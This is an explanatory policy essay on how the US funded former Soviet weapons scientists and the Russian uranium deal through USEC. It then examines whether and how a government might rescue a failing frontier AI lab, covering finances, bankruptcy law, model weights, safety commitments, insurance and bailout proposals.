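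The weapons scientists had lost most of their income. Ball and Gerber report in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* that state funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. Officials at the aid programmes later estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists had worked in the Soviet institutes.

Iran offered former bioweapons scientists up to $5,000 a month, far more than they could earn in a year in Russia, according to a December 1998 New York Times article cited in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology). Most refused, but their colleagues said that at least five had gone. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) judged that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets by then, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories. The low number could mean that the aid was working, or that most of these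 people would never have helped a hostile state.

### How the money reached Russia

In 1991 US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored a law that let the Defense Department pay for securing and destroying Soviet weapons. According to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001), Congress had authorised more than $3 billion since 1992 for the Nunn-Lugar programme in Russia and six other former Soviet states.

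Under a 1992 agreement, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to pay weapons scientists for peaceful research. A similar centre opened in Kyiv. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) describes how a grant worked. A team of scientists sent a proposal through its institute to its own government for approval. American officials then checked whether the research was sound, whether at least half the team were senior weapons scientists, and whether the work could help anyone make weapons. For example, they rejected a proposal for a rocket designed to launch several satellites because it could also carry several warheads.

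The centres paid successful applicants directly into their bank accounts, at $20 to $22 a day for senior scientists. The average Russian wage was about $4 a day, so a senior scientist earned as much in 50 days on a project as an average worker did in about 260. By March 2001 the centres had received $328.5 million for projects, almost half of it from the US government.

The largest payments went through a commercial deal. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium over 20 years, after Russia had diluted it into reactor fuel. If Russia mixed one tonne of 90 per cent uranium with *b* tonnes of 1.5 per cent uranium to make fuel at 4.4 per cent, then

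90 + 1.5*b* = 4.4 × (1 + *b*),

so *b* is about 29.5. Each tonne of weapons uranium would yield about 30 tonnes of fuel. At 25 kilograms a bomb, the 500 tonnes could have made 20,000 bombs, and American power stations burned it instead. When the two governments signed, they expected Russia to receive about $12 billion, according to GAO. Russia got a far larger income from this trade than from grants, and it had to destroy bomb material to earn it.

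### Did the grants keep scientists from hostile states?

In 2002 and 2003 Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success, and 38 per cent had never applied. Ball and Gerber wrote at the start of their PONARS Eurasia memo on the survey, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, that they had seen no evidence that the aid programmes were effective.

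*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth of the Russian scientists surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state. In a lecture on the survey, Ball gave the figure as 21 per cent and named Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea as possible destinations. The figure was 12 per cent among scientists with a Western grant and 25 per cent among those without one. Ball concluded that the grant "programs work".

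The percentages are slightly inconsistent, since two equal groups at 12 and 25 per cent would average 18.5 per cent, not 21. The bigger problem is that the grants did not go to scientists at random. Someone who wins a Western grant probably already speaks English, publishes abroad and has Western colleagues, and so has better options than Iran even without the grant. The survey adjusted for some differences between scientists, but it could not measure everything that makes someone likely to win a grant. Scientists who would consider moving may also never do so.

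The survey missed most of the scientists who designed nuclear weapons, the group that mattered most, because Russia's nuclear ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes. Among the scientists it did reach, those with weapons experience were neither more nor less willing to go than the others. That is reassuring about the weapons scientists, but it weakens the case for a programme that selected people by their weapons experience. The State Department paid for the survey to evaluate its own grants, which is a reason for some caution, though the researchers did publish the awkward one-fifth figure.

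### The $500 experiment

A private programme provides better evidence on who stays in science. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced $100 million for former Soviet scientists. The first grants went out within four months of their announcement in 1993. More than 26,000 scientists received $500 each, about a year's salary, for a total of roughly $13 million.

The foundation needed a quick way to choose, so it accepted any applicant with three publications in leading journals since 1988 who met a few simple conditions. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) uses this rule to compare very similar scientists. Suppose two physicists each published two papers in 1992, and one had an earlier paper from 1988 while the other had one from 1987. Only the physicist with the 1988 paper qualified. That one-year gap should have little to do with talent or ambition, so if those who qualified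 later differ from those who didn't across many such pairs, the grant is probably the reason.

Not everyone who qualified applied, and imperfect name matching made some unqualified scientists look like recipients. The measured share receiving a grant therefore rose by only 15 percentage points at the 1988 line. Papers published between 1994 and 1997 rose there by about 0.4 per scientist. If the grant caused that rise, it added about 2.7 papers (0.4 ÷ 0.15) for each scientist who received one because of the rule. Ganguli's main estimate was lower, at 1.9 extra papers, compared with a total of 1.7 papers for scientists just below the line.

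The grant also raised the chance that a scientist was still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points, from a baseline of 50 per cent. This is a very large effect for $500, but the estimate is probably imprecise, because dividing by 0.15 multiplies any error almost seven times. A simpler comparison, which counts all scientists who were just eligible whether or not they took the money, shows a 20 per cent increase in papers a year. The published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), reports that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the eligibility cutoff, and that the effects lasted.

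The money kept people in science outside Moscow, where other jobs and grants were scarce. It did not do so in Moscow, but there it reduced emigration among those who stayed in science. A second grant of $1,000 for the best teams raised their leaders' emigration by 5.7 percentage points, perhaps because a few more productive years made it easier to find a job abroad.

The scientists in the study were basic researchers, mostly outside the weapons institutes, and those who emigrated went mainly to the West. The study shows that small sums can hold a scientific workforce together when its usual funder disappears, but not how many weapons designers would otherwise have gone to Iran. It also suggests that acting quickly is valuable, since $500 paid a researcher for a year in 1993 and would have covered much less time once wages recovered.

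### Paying people who still made weapons

The Energy Department ran its own programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paired weapons institutes with American laboratories and companies. GAO reviewed 79 of its projects and 15 defence institutes, according to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that only 37 per cent of the $63.5 million spent by June 1998 had gone to institutes in the former Soviet Union. The rest stayed in the United States, mostly with the department's own laboratories. Taxes and overheads at the institutes further reduced what reached the scientists.

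Some of the scientists receiving the money were still working on Russia's weapons of mass destruction. Funding them made some sense, because Russia was going to keep some nuclear weapons and a designer with a steady job at home had little reason to emigrate. But a grant that pays for part of a scientist's year also helps the institute keep that scientist for the rest of it. Suppose an institute needs 60 days of weapons work a year from each of a group of scientists who would leave without a full income. If foreigners pay for the other 160 working days, the Russian government gets its weapons work for little more than a quarter of the salary bill. The American officials who reviewed the science centres' projects knew of this risk and considered whether a grant would sustain a weapons institute that might otherwise have cut back.

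Congress responded by barring the Energy Department from paying anyone who was then working on chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to carry them, or anyone who had never worked on weapons. The department also began to require that at least 65 per cent of each project's money go abroad.

The second ban proved hard to enforce. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payments to about 6,450 people on 97 projects and found that more than half claimed no weapons experience. Some 972 were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. The programme was meant to prevent the spread of old expertise, but officials at ten weapons institutes told GAO that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, and so replace their ageing staff.

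By then Russia's economy had recovered, and a senior official of its atomic energy agency said the programme was no longer relevant. The Energy Department had no plan for ending it and was funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department had already judged able to manage without American help. It had also extended the programme to Iraq and Libya. The department claimed to have helped create 2,790 lasting private jobs, but it relied on companies and institutes to report them honestly. At one institute it counted 350 jobs, but officials could account for only 160, most of them part-time.

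Supporters had asked for more money. Around the time of the first GAO review, the Arms Control Association's *Maintaining the Proliferation Fight In the Former Soviet Union* argued that even a request for more than $1 billion across all these programmes was too small for the threat. That was a reasonable view in 1999, soon after Russia's financial crisis. But nobody had said in advance what would mark the end of the emergency, and the American laboratories that shared the money had no reason to ask.

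### What foreign money opened

The grants gave foreigners access to institutes that had been closed to them. Staff from the science centres could visit the sites of funded research, examine the equipment and papers, and interview the scientists in private. They spent a day on site at least once during each project and heard from most teams about once a week. The US Defense Contract Audit Agency, which had tried and failed to trace Lockheed's payments in the 1970s, carried out 84 audits of science-centre projects in 1999 and 2000. Technical experts took part in 44 of them.

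Those audits found mostly small problems. Many scientists recorded their budgeted hours instead of the hours they had worked, usually because they had worked longer. One man in Ukraine charged for time he spent in hospital and repaid the money. At a Russian institute where some scientists could not show that they had done the work, the State Department stopped new funding until the institute fixed the problem.

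The visitors could see only what they were paying for. GAO listed the limits:

- Auditors had no right to ask what scientists did on other days, and three-quarters of the senior scientists worked on American-funded projects for 100 days or fewer in 2000. Only about 3 per cent worked on them for 200 days or more.
- The agreements did not forbid weapons research, and in Russia some of that research was nuclear.
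- Auditors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit.
- The host government could keep an institute out altogether by not forwarding its proposals. Four biological institutes under Russia's defence ministry never sent one.

The last limit matters most. The Americans wanted to visit these four institutes above all, because Russia had inherited a huge secret bioweapons programme and its intentions for what remained were unclear. Foreign funding secured access only where the Russian government agreed to it. A licensing regulator, such as the FDA at BioPort, could stop a plant from selling anything until its inspectors had seen everything they wanted to see. The State Department could only withhold funding, which hurt an institute with no other income but had no effect on one with a military budget.

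GAO's 1999 review concluded that some projects may also have given Russian scientists defence-related information by accident. GAO repeated the warning that year in testimony about security at the Energy Department's laboratories. Joint research requires both sides to talk, so officials could reduce this risk but not remove it.

Russia ended the cooperation when it no longer needed the money. It announced in 2010 that it would leave the Moscow centre, which later moved to Kazakhstan, and it let the original Nunn-Lugar agreement lapse in 2013. The destruction of the missiles was permanent, but American officials lost the regular visits that had given them much of their knowledge of the institutes.

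### A buyer that competed with the fuel it bought

The uranium deal depended on a single American buyer, the United States Enrichment Corporation. Congress had created this state-owned company in 1992 to take over the government's two enrichment plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. On 14 January 1994 it signed the contract to buy the diluted uranium from Techsnabexport, Russia's state trading company, according to the Department of Energy.

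The corporation, later called USEC, was therefore buying fuel that competed with its own. Suppose fuel sells at 80 a unit, Russian fuel costs USEC 90 under the contract, and an extra unit from its own plants costs 70. USEC loses 10 on each Russian unit and gains 10 on each of its own, so it is better off by 20 whenever it replaces a Russian unit with its own. The country would rather have the Russian unit, because buying it removes bomb material. If Russian fuel costs only 60, USEC has the opposite incentive, to buy everything Russia offers and run down its own plants. That is good for disarmament, but the country loses its ability to enrich uranium.

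Falkenrath (1996) described the conflict of interest before the government sold USEC. American import quotas also made it hard to pay Russia the full value of its uranium, and Falkenrath accused USEC of using that problem to distract attention from its own position. The government could have moved the buying role to a public agency or a company with no plants, but it left it with USEC and sold the company on the stock market in July 1998, raising about $1.9 billion.

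In 1995, GAO suggested that the government consider terms to protect the public if USEC sold for too little, such as a right to recover some of the gains, and ways to get value for USEC's surplus uranium. Before the sale, the Energy Department gave the company about 45,000 tonnes of natural uranium. This presumably raised the price investors paid for USEC, though nobody can say by how much.

The conflict appeared within two years. The market price of enrichment fell, and USEC said the Russian deal could cost it $200 million to $300 million and threatened to stop acting as the government's agent. The energy secretary, Bill Richardson, dared it to resign and began preparing to replace it. Nuclear Engineering International reported that USEC stayed on after the government decided to give it $115 million. Richardson's threat was believable because a new agent with Russian fuel to sell would have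 become a serious competitor to USEC. The threat may have done as much as the money to keep USEC in the deal.

In 1998 President Clinton set up a committee of senior officials to monitor how USEC handled the agreement. GAO found in December 2000 that the committee had not done so adequately, according to Government Executive (2001). Nuclear Engineering International's *Russian uranium troubles US producers* summarised GAO as finding that USEC had not managed to balance profit against national security. By December 2000, nearly half of the enriched uranium USEC sold each year came from Russia, so the company could not easily have walked away. A U.S. House committee spent a year examining whether the sale had followed the law and whether USEC had kept its promises.

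The government also kept supporting USEC in less visible ways. Some 9,550 tonnes of the uranium it had given the company turned out to contain technetium, a radioactive contaminant. The Energy Department made agreements with USEC to clean up the uranium, and GAO's *U.S. Enrichment Corporation Privatization* (2006) found that USEC's delays in providing data hindered the department's oversight. The department later paid for clean-up at Portsmouth by giving USEC uranium to sell. In 2011 GAO concluded that this broke the law requiring officials to deposit money they receive in the Treasury. That law exists so that Congress decides how to spend public money, and paying in uranium avoided a congressional vote.

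### From USEC to Centrus

USEC's plants used an old process that needed roughly 50 times as much electricity as the centrifuges of its European and Russian competitors. USEC closed Portsmouth in 2001 and hoped to replace Paducah with a centrifuge plant based on an Energy Department design. It asked the department to guarantee $2 billion of loans for the plant. In 2009 officials decided the technology was not ready and did not grant the guarantee.

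They did not let the project end either. From 2012 the department paid 80 per cent of a $350 million programme to test the centrifuges. It also supplied depleted uranium for Paducah to enrich, keeping the plant running for another year, until May 2013. Demand had fallen after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The last Russian shipment arrived in December 2013.

On 5 March 2014 USEC filed for bankruptcy, owing $530 million on notes due that October. The noteholders exchanged their notes for $200 million of new debt and about 79 per cent of the shares, and the old shareholders kept 5 per cent. The company left bankruptcy that September as Centrus Energy. During the bankruptcy, an Energy Department laboratory paid the company to keep its test centrifuges in Ohio running. The government thus protected the technology rather than the investors, much as the Pentagon had at Iridium. The funding later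 ran out, and the centrifuges stopped in 2016.

The argument for bringing them back is about defence. American nuclear warheads need tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half about every 12 years, and the government makes it in civilian power reactors in Tennessee. Officials hold that the fuel for those reactors must not come with a promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. Imported fuel usually does, and so does fuel from the only large enrichment plant now operating in the United States, which the European company Urenco runs in New Mexico with European centrifuges. The Navy will also eventually need new highly enriched uranium for its submarines and aircraft carriers.

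The need is real, but the case for urgency is weaker. The government can dilute its own surplus weapons uranium, as Russia did, and officials have found enough to supply the tritium reactors until about 2040. The ban on foreign-origin fuel also partly depends on interpretation, and in 2014 GAO called for a review of it. A better reason to act early is that an enrichment plant takes many years to build, and engineers who have left for other jobs are hard to replace.

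The civilian case grew stronger after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia then supplied about a quarter of the enriched uranium that American power stations used. In 2024 Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers until the end of 2027. Some new reactor designs also need fuel enriched to almost 20 per cent, for which Russia had been the only commercial supplier.

In 2019 the Energy Department gave Centrus a no-bid contract of about $115 million to build 16 centrifuges in Ohio for this kind of fuel. Centrus delivered its first 20 kilograms in November 2023 and more than 900 kilograms in total by mid-2025. But it still earned most of its fuel revenue by reselling uranium that others had enriched, including Russian uranium that it needed waivers from the import ban to bring in, so the government was again supporting domestic enrichment through a company that depended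 on foreign supply.

In January 2026 the department awarded $2.7 billion for new enrichment, split equally among a Centrus subsidiary, the French company Orano and the American start-up General Matter. The department had relied on a single company since 1992. Funding three companies costs more at the start, but if one fails or demands better terms, officials will be able to turn to the other two.

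## How a frontier AI lab differs from the rescued firms

The rescued firms had run short of private money before a government helped them. No frontier AI lab has reached that point, although OpenAI still depends on investors to cover its losses.

### Are the labs failing?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, get most of their income from selling AI. Google and Meta also train frontier models but can pay for this with advertising revenue. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and so had to publish its accounts. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from investor documents reported by the Wall Street Journal.

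| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.57 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion, before staff pay in shares |
| Previous quarter's operating result | Profit of $0.97 billion | Loss of $10.1 billion |
| Future spending commitments | $900.9 billion | No published total |

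Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on expensive computing bought at short notice (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its commitments, mostly for computing, run to 2045 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). OpenAI's losses, as reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), exclude another $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

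The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against corporate concentration, argues in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* that AI is in a bubble. It says AI companies are borrowing to fund spending that they could repay only if their revenue rose enormously, and that poor disclosure hides the risk. Anthropic's filing partly supports the first point. The company expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall due before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Its revenue is running at $68 billion a year, so revenue has to grow by more than half just to cover those payments, which don't include staff pay.

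Anthropic made a profit in the second quarter, so the institute's claim that AI companies have not learned how to make one is out of date. Governments now restrict who may use the best models, which also makes it hard to defend the institute's view that AI is not strategically important.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues against a bubble, at least for Anthropic. He calls the company profitable and notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its net loss of $104 billion over nine months includes a $94 billion accounting charge related to financing agreements, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Most of that charge arose because notes that convert into shares rose in value with the company. Mowshowitz wrote before Anthropic reported its third-quarter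 operating loss, but that loss was small and included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

Investors still want to fund Anthropic. It raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and its shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The high share price doesn't settle whether Anthropic differs from the rescued firms, because prices are also high in a bubble.

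A company can grow quickly and still depend on outside money. OpenAI's revenue rose by about $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters, while its costs rose by about $4.1 billion, or roughly $1.25 for every extra dollar of revenue. Some of that money went on models it has not sold yet, so the ratio may improve. For now, revenue covers a little less than half of its operating costs, and OpenAI would be in trouble soon after investors stopped funding it. In October it also reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) repeats the Journal's judgement that the company "remains far off from profitability".

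Neither lab is therefore commercially failing in the sense that Rolls-Royce or Hynix was. The question is what would happen if their funding stopped, and some of Anthropic's could shrink at a bad moment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its support to revenue targets. The Broadcom notes cover Anthropic's chip rent, and their interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. If the whole $42 billion stayed unpaid for five years, it would grow to about $65 billion.

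Spending commitments also differ from debts because some can be cancelled. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or roughly $45 billion in total. But according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave for under $4 billion. SpaceX, which trains a rival model, Grok, could withdraw just as quickly.

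### What a rescuer would be buying

| | Rolls-Royce's engines | Hynix's memory chips | A frontier lab's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Useful for decades | Useful for a few years | Weights, which date within months |
| Plant | Its own specialised works | Its own specialised factories | Largely leased computers that others can use |
| Staff | Few similar employers nearby | Few similar employers in the country | Several rivals hiring in the same city |
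| Customers | Tied to the engine by the aircraft | Can switch | Can switch |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. This makes an existing model cheap to preserve. A government that feared losing one could pay for a copy without rescuing the company, but it could not copy an engine works in the same way. A thief can also copy the weights while the owner still has them.

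A seized copy of a frontier model would soon lose its value. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, estimates that it would fall behind the best commercial models within a quarter and might be behind what hobbyists could run themselves within a year. The Pentagon kept Iridium's satellites in service for a flat fee, but a state that wanted to stay at the AI frontier would have to pay for each new model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the growth in the cost of the leading edge at 2 to 3.5 times a year. At that rate, if a leading training run costs $1 billion today, one three years from now would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion.

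Leased computing also weakens the case for a rescue. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the policy writer Anton Leicht points out that much of the money in AI has so far only been promised, to build data centres and buy chips. Other companies could take over the centres that exist, though at lower prices. A car factory has few other uses, so more is lost when one closes.

Customers can leave as well. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers in April, according to the payments company Ramp, and that some customers were considering cheaper open models. OpenAI's business sales then doubled in the third quarter. Anthropic said that price cuts and discounts had cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Switching is harder for a company that has built its software around one model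 than for a casual user, but no lab's customers are as captive as an airline with Rolls-Royce engines on its aircraft. If customers expect a lab to fail, they may leave before the state can arrange a rescue.

### Could another lab take its place?

At the start of 2026 the top position on AI leaderboards was changing hands every few weeks, according to jhallard, and American labs led Chinese ones by about seven months. The Pentagon's behaviour suggests that it can replace a lab. In early 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of Claude, which it probably would not have done if it believed it needed that one lab. But it had first threatened to use emergency powers to change Anthropic's terms, so it evidently wanted Anthropic's models as well as the alternatives.

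Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are weaker substitutes for the most demanding work. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in a browser's code into working attacks. The strongest closed models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated break-in with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results.

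On these results, the case for a rescue depends on what the government needs a model for. It has plenty of alternatives if it needs a capable assistant for office work or programming, but only a few American labs can supply the best available model for attacking or defending networks.

Those labs might also fail together. Leicht finds it hard to see how OpenAI could collapse and the rest of the industry survive, because its deals link so many companies and investors would lose confidence in all of them. Suppose a lab fails, and each of four rivals has a 20 per cent chance of failing in the same year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. If half of each rival's risk comes from a market panic that would make all four fail, that chance is at least 10 per cent, more than 60 times higher.

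Some AI capability would survive even a financial panic. Google and Meta could keep funding AI from their other income, although they might spend less if no other labs were competing with them. Existing models would still run, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The main effect would be slower progress, which matters to a government mostly if a rival state keeps developing AI.

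### What bankruptcy would do

No frontier lab has gone through bankruptcy, so the answer comes from applying general US law to a new kind of company.

The lab would probably try a reorganisation first, which would let it choose which contracts to keep. A data-centre company whose contract it dropped could claim damages, but only alongside other unsecured creditors, so most of the $900.9 billion in Anthropic's case would never have to be paid in cash. Its suppliers and their lenders would bear the loss. The law caps a landlord's claim for a dropped property lease at between one and three years' rent. It is unsettled whether rented computing counts as a property lease or a service, and many billions of dollars depend on the answer.

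The lab would also have to pay for any computing it kept using. Anthropic's commitments for the year starting October 2026 total $70.7 billion, nearly $6 billion a month, and few lenders could finance that for a bankrupt company. The managers would probably stop training new models and keep serving paying customers. That would preserve the current model, but the lab would fall behind the frontier.

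A frontier AI lab's model weights would be part of the property available to creditors, however the law classifies them. The lab could protect them as a trade secret, but it is unsettled whether US copyright covers numbers produced by an automated process. This matters to lenders because securing a claim on copyrighted property can require different steps. Licensing copies to several licensees would raise more money than selling the weights to one owner, but would make a leak more likely.

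If nobody bought a bankrupt lab's models, the trustee might want to stop paying to protect them. Bankruptcy law normally lets a trustee abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. But in *Midlantic*, a 1986 case about toxic waste, the Supreme Court held that a trustee could not abandon property in breach of state laws that protect public health or safety from identified hazards. No court has decided whether a model that can break into computer networks is such a hazard, and a judge would first need a law that identified it as one.

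**User data.** If a company's privacy policy forbids the sale of personal information, a US court can approve a sale that departs from the policy only after appointing an ombudsman and considering the privacy losses. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe was sold in 2025, many states objected, and the winning bidder, a non-profit led by 23andMe's founder, promised to honour the company's privacy policy. The rule covers information that people give when they buy something for personal or household use. It probably doesn't cover an employee's conversations with a chatbot on a company account, so the employer would have to rely on its contract with the chatbot's provider.

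Like British Energy's reactors, a lab's weights still need trained people to look after them when the money stops coming in, but no agency comparable to the nuclear inspectorate licenses AI labs. The security staff who guard the weights could leave at any time. Much of their pay may be in shares that would be worth little by then, and US bankruptcy law gives unpaid wages priority only up to $17,150 a person. A judge can approve bonuses to keep ordinary staff, but the rules are much stricter for senior executives.

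### Who could buy the lab

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and the president can block them. The committee can also review bankruptcy sales, as it did when a Chinese group bought A123's battery business. Its powers might not cover a foreign company that only licenses a copy of a model's weights, because that company would not be buying a business.

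Export controls could fill the gap. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person its two most advanced models. The order covered foreign nationals living in the US. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. A buyer would face the same difficulty with its own foreign engineers.

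The most likely buyers of a failing frontier lab are American, so foreign-investment review would not apply to them. Google and Amazon already have financial ties to Anthropic. Antitrust officials might object to either buying it, but merger law is more lenient when a company is about to fail and no buyer less harmful to competition is available. If a rival bought the lab, the government would have one fewer substitute if another lab failed.

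### Whether a buyer would have to keep the safety commitments

Anthropic's main commitments are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews. The company wrote the policy itself in 2023 and has revised it several times since. A buyer that took the weights and the staff but not the company itself would probably have no duty to follow the policy unless the sale contract required it.

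Anthropic's legal structure offers more protection, but that protection is tied to the company itself. Its certificate of incorporation commits it to developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). Neither would transfer in a sale of the company's assets. If creditors took over the company itself, a reorganisation plan could change the certificate and cancel the trust's special shares, which carry no right to money. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the public purpose, and shareholders whose shares had become worthless would have little reason to do so.

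State law may bind a buyer more firmly. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights. A bankrupt developer still has to obey state law. But the law may not cover a firm that only runs a model it bought, because it defines a developer as someone who has trained a frontier model.

The easiest way to keep the commitments is to write them into the sale. A judge can approve a lower bid if the company has good reasons for preferring it, and the managers could argue that a careful owner reduces the risk of lawsuits. Creditors who would lose money might well object, and no court has said how much weight safety should carry.

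### Charity hazard

An accident could also bankrupt a lab. Insurers could help limit that risk, because they can inspect a customer, charge more for dangerous behaviour or refuse cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when this reduces harm despite moral hazard. One obstacle is charity hazard, where a company expects to lose less because the government might bail it out.

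Suppose a lab has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A precaution that costs $0.3 billion a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $0.5 billion of damage a year, so it is worth buying. Whether anyone buys it depends on who expects to pay for the damage.

| Who expects to pay | Average yearly saving to the payer | Worth $0.3 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| A lab that could pay the full $100 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |
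| A lab with $20 billion of assets | $0.1 billion | No |
| The same lab, if it expects the state to cover half its loss | $0.05 billion | No |
| An insurer that covers the full $100 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |
| An insurer that expects the state to pay everything above $20 billion | $0.1 billion | No |

The insurer could offer the lab a discount larger than the cost of the precaution. But the lab with $20 billion would not voluntarily buy full cover, which would cost at least $1 billion a year, because its own average loss is only $0.2 billion. Expecting a rescue makes cover even less attractive to the lab. If the insurer also expects help, it no longer has a reason to demand the precaution.

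Trout therefore concludes that insurance is unlikely to restrain AI labs unless governments make catastrophe cover compulsory and stop each lab from using an insurer that it alone owns. He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the labs, because competing insurers may underprice risks to win business. Sceptics reply that insurers have often failed to monitor their customers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the research. His argument also relies on courts holding labs liable for the damage they cause. BioPort did not face that liability for its vaccine because the Pentagon took it on.

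### Tacit knowledge

According to jhallard, the main obstacle to seizing a lab is tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that people have not written down. Labs have no fixed recipe for a good model. Researchers rely on judgement about which experiments to trust, and a few specialists can make the difference between a leading lab and an average one. Meta hired top researchers from its competitors for tens of millions of dollars each and had still not caught up by early 2026. Qimonda's know-how also reached China more through its engineers than through its patents.

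The essay traces what might happen if the government forced an unwilling lab to change its models. Staff stop working late, and a few senior researchers resign. Investors worry about political interference, so the lab struggles to pay for its computing. The government then guarantees its loans in return for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff, and Claude's development "now moves at the speed of Lockheed Martin". The state ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind. The essay presents this as a thought experiment with invented details.

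Staff at a failing lab would have less reason to resist a takeover than staff at a successful one, and some might welcome a sponsor that could pay their wages and keep the computers running. The staff of Rolls-Royce had good reason to welcome nationalisation in 1971. Whether people stayed would then depend on whether they had somewhere better to go, as it did for the Soviet scientists who received $500 grants.

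If one lab fails while the others prosper, its researchers can move to a rival within days, since California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The state would struggle to keep the team together, but it would have less need to, because the researchers' skills would stay in the country. If every lab loses its funding at once, the researchers have fewer offers, and the state could keep a team together for less money. A rescue would also be easiest to justify then. Some of the researchers the state most wanted might still refuse classified or military work, and many of them are rich enough to do so.

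Automation may weaken the obstacle too. If AI does most of the research, a lab could come to depend on a few executives, whom a government can replace or pressure far more easily than hundreds of researchers. Anthropic's business plan relies on this automation, according to Mowshowitz, and the company says it will lose to competitors without it. The essay leaves open whether the last 50 or so researchers would also become replaceable.

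## What is proposed for a failing AI lab

People who debate what to do about a failing AI lab mostly disagree about what the country would lose if it failed. Some think investors would bear the loss and a bankruptcy court could handle the failure. Others would turn the lab into a public laboratory, or have the government own shares in it before trouble starts. The Trump administration supports the industry less directly, and critics already call that support a bailout.

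### Leave it to the bankruptcy court

On 29 October 2026 Casar and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, introduced their resolution against an AI bailout with eleven other Democrats. *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives* opposes emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, money from the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund, share purchases and debt guarantees. It also covers financial firms that lose money on AI. Executives who broke the law or took excessive risks would have to return their gains and anything they had bought with them, including art and "survival bunkers".

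The Open Markets Institute says governments have usually justified bailouts by claiming that a company is too important to lose, or that it deserves help because it is basically sound or the victim of an outside shock. It thinks neither justification would apply to AI companies. In particular, it denies that they resemble banks, whose failures spread to other firms. The Revolving Door Project would rule out public funds "under any circumstance".

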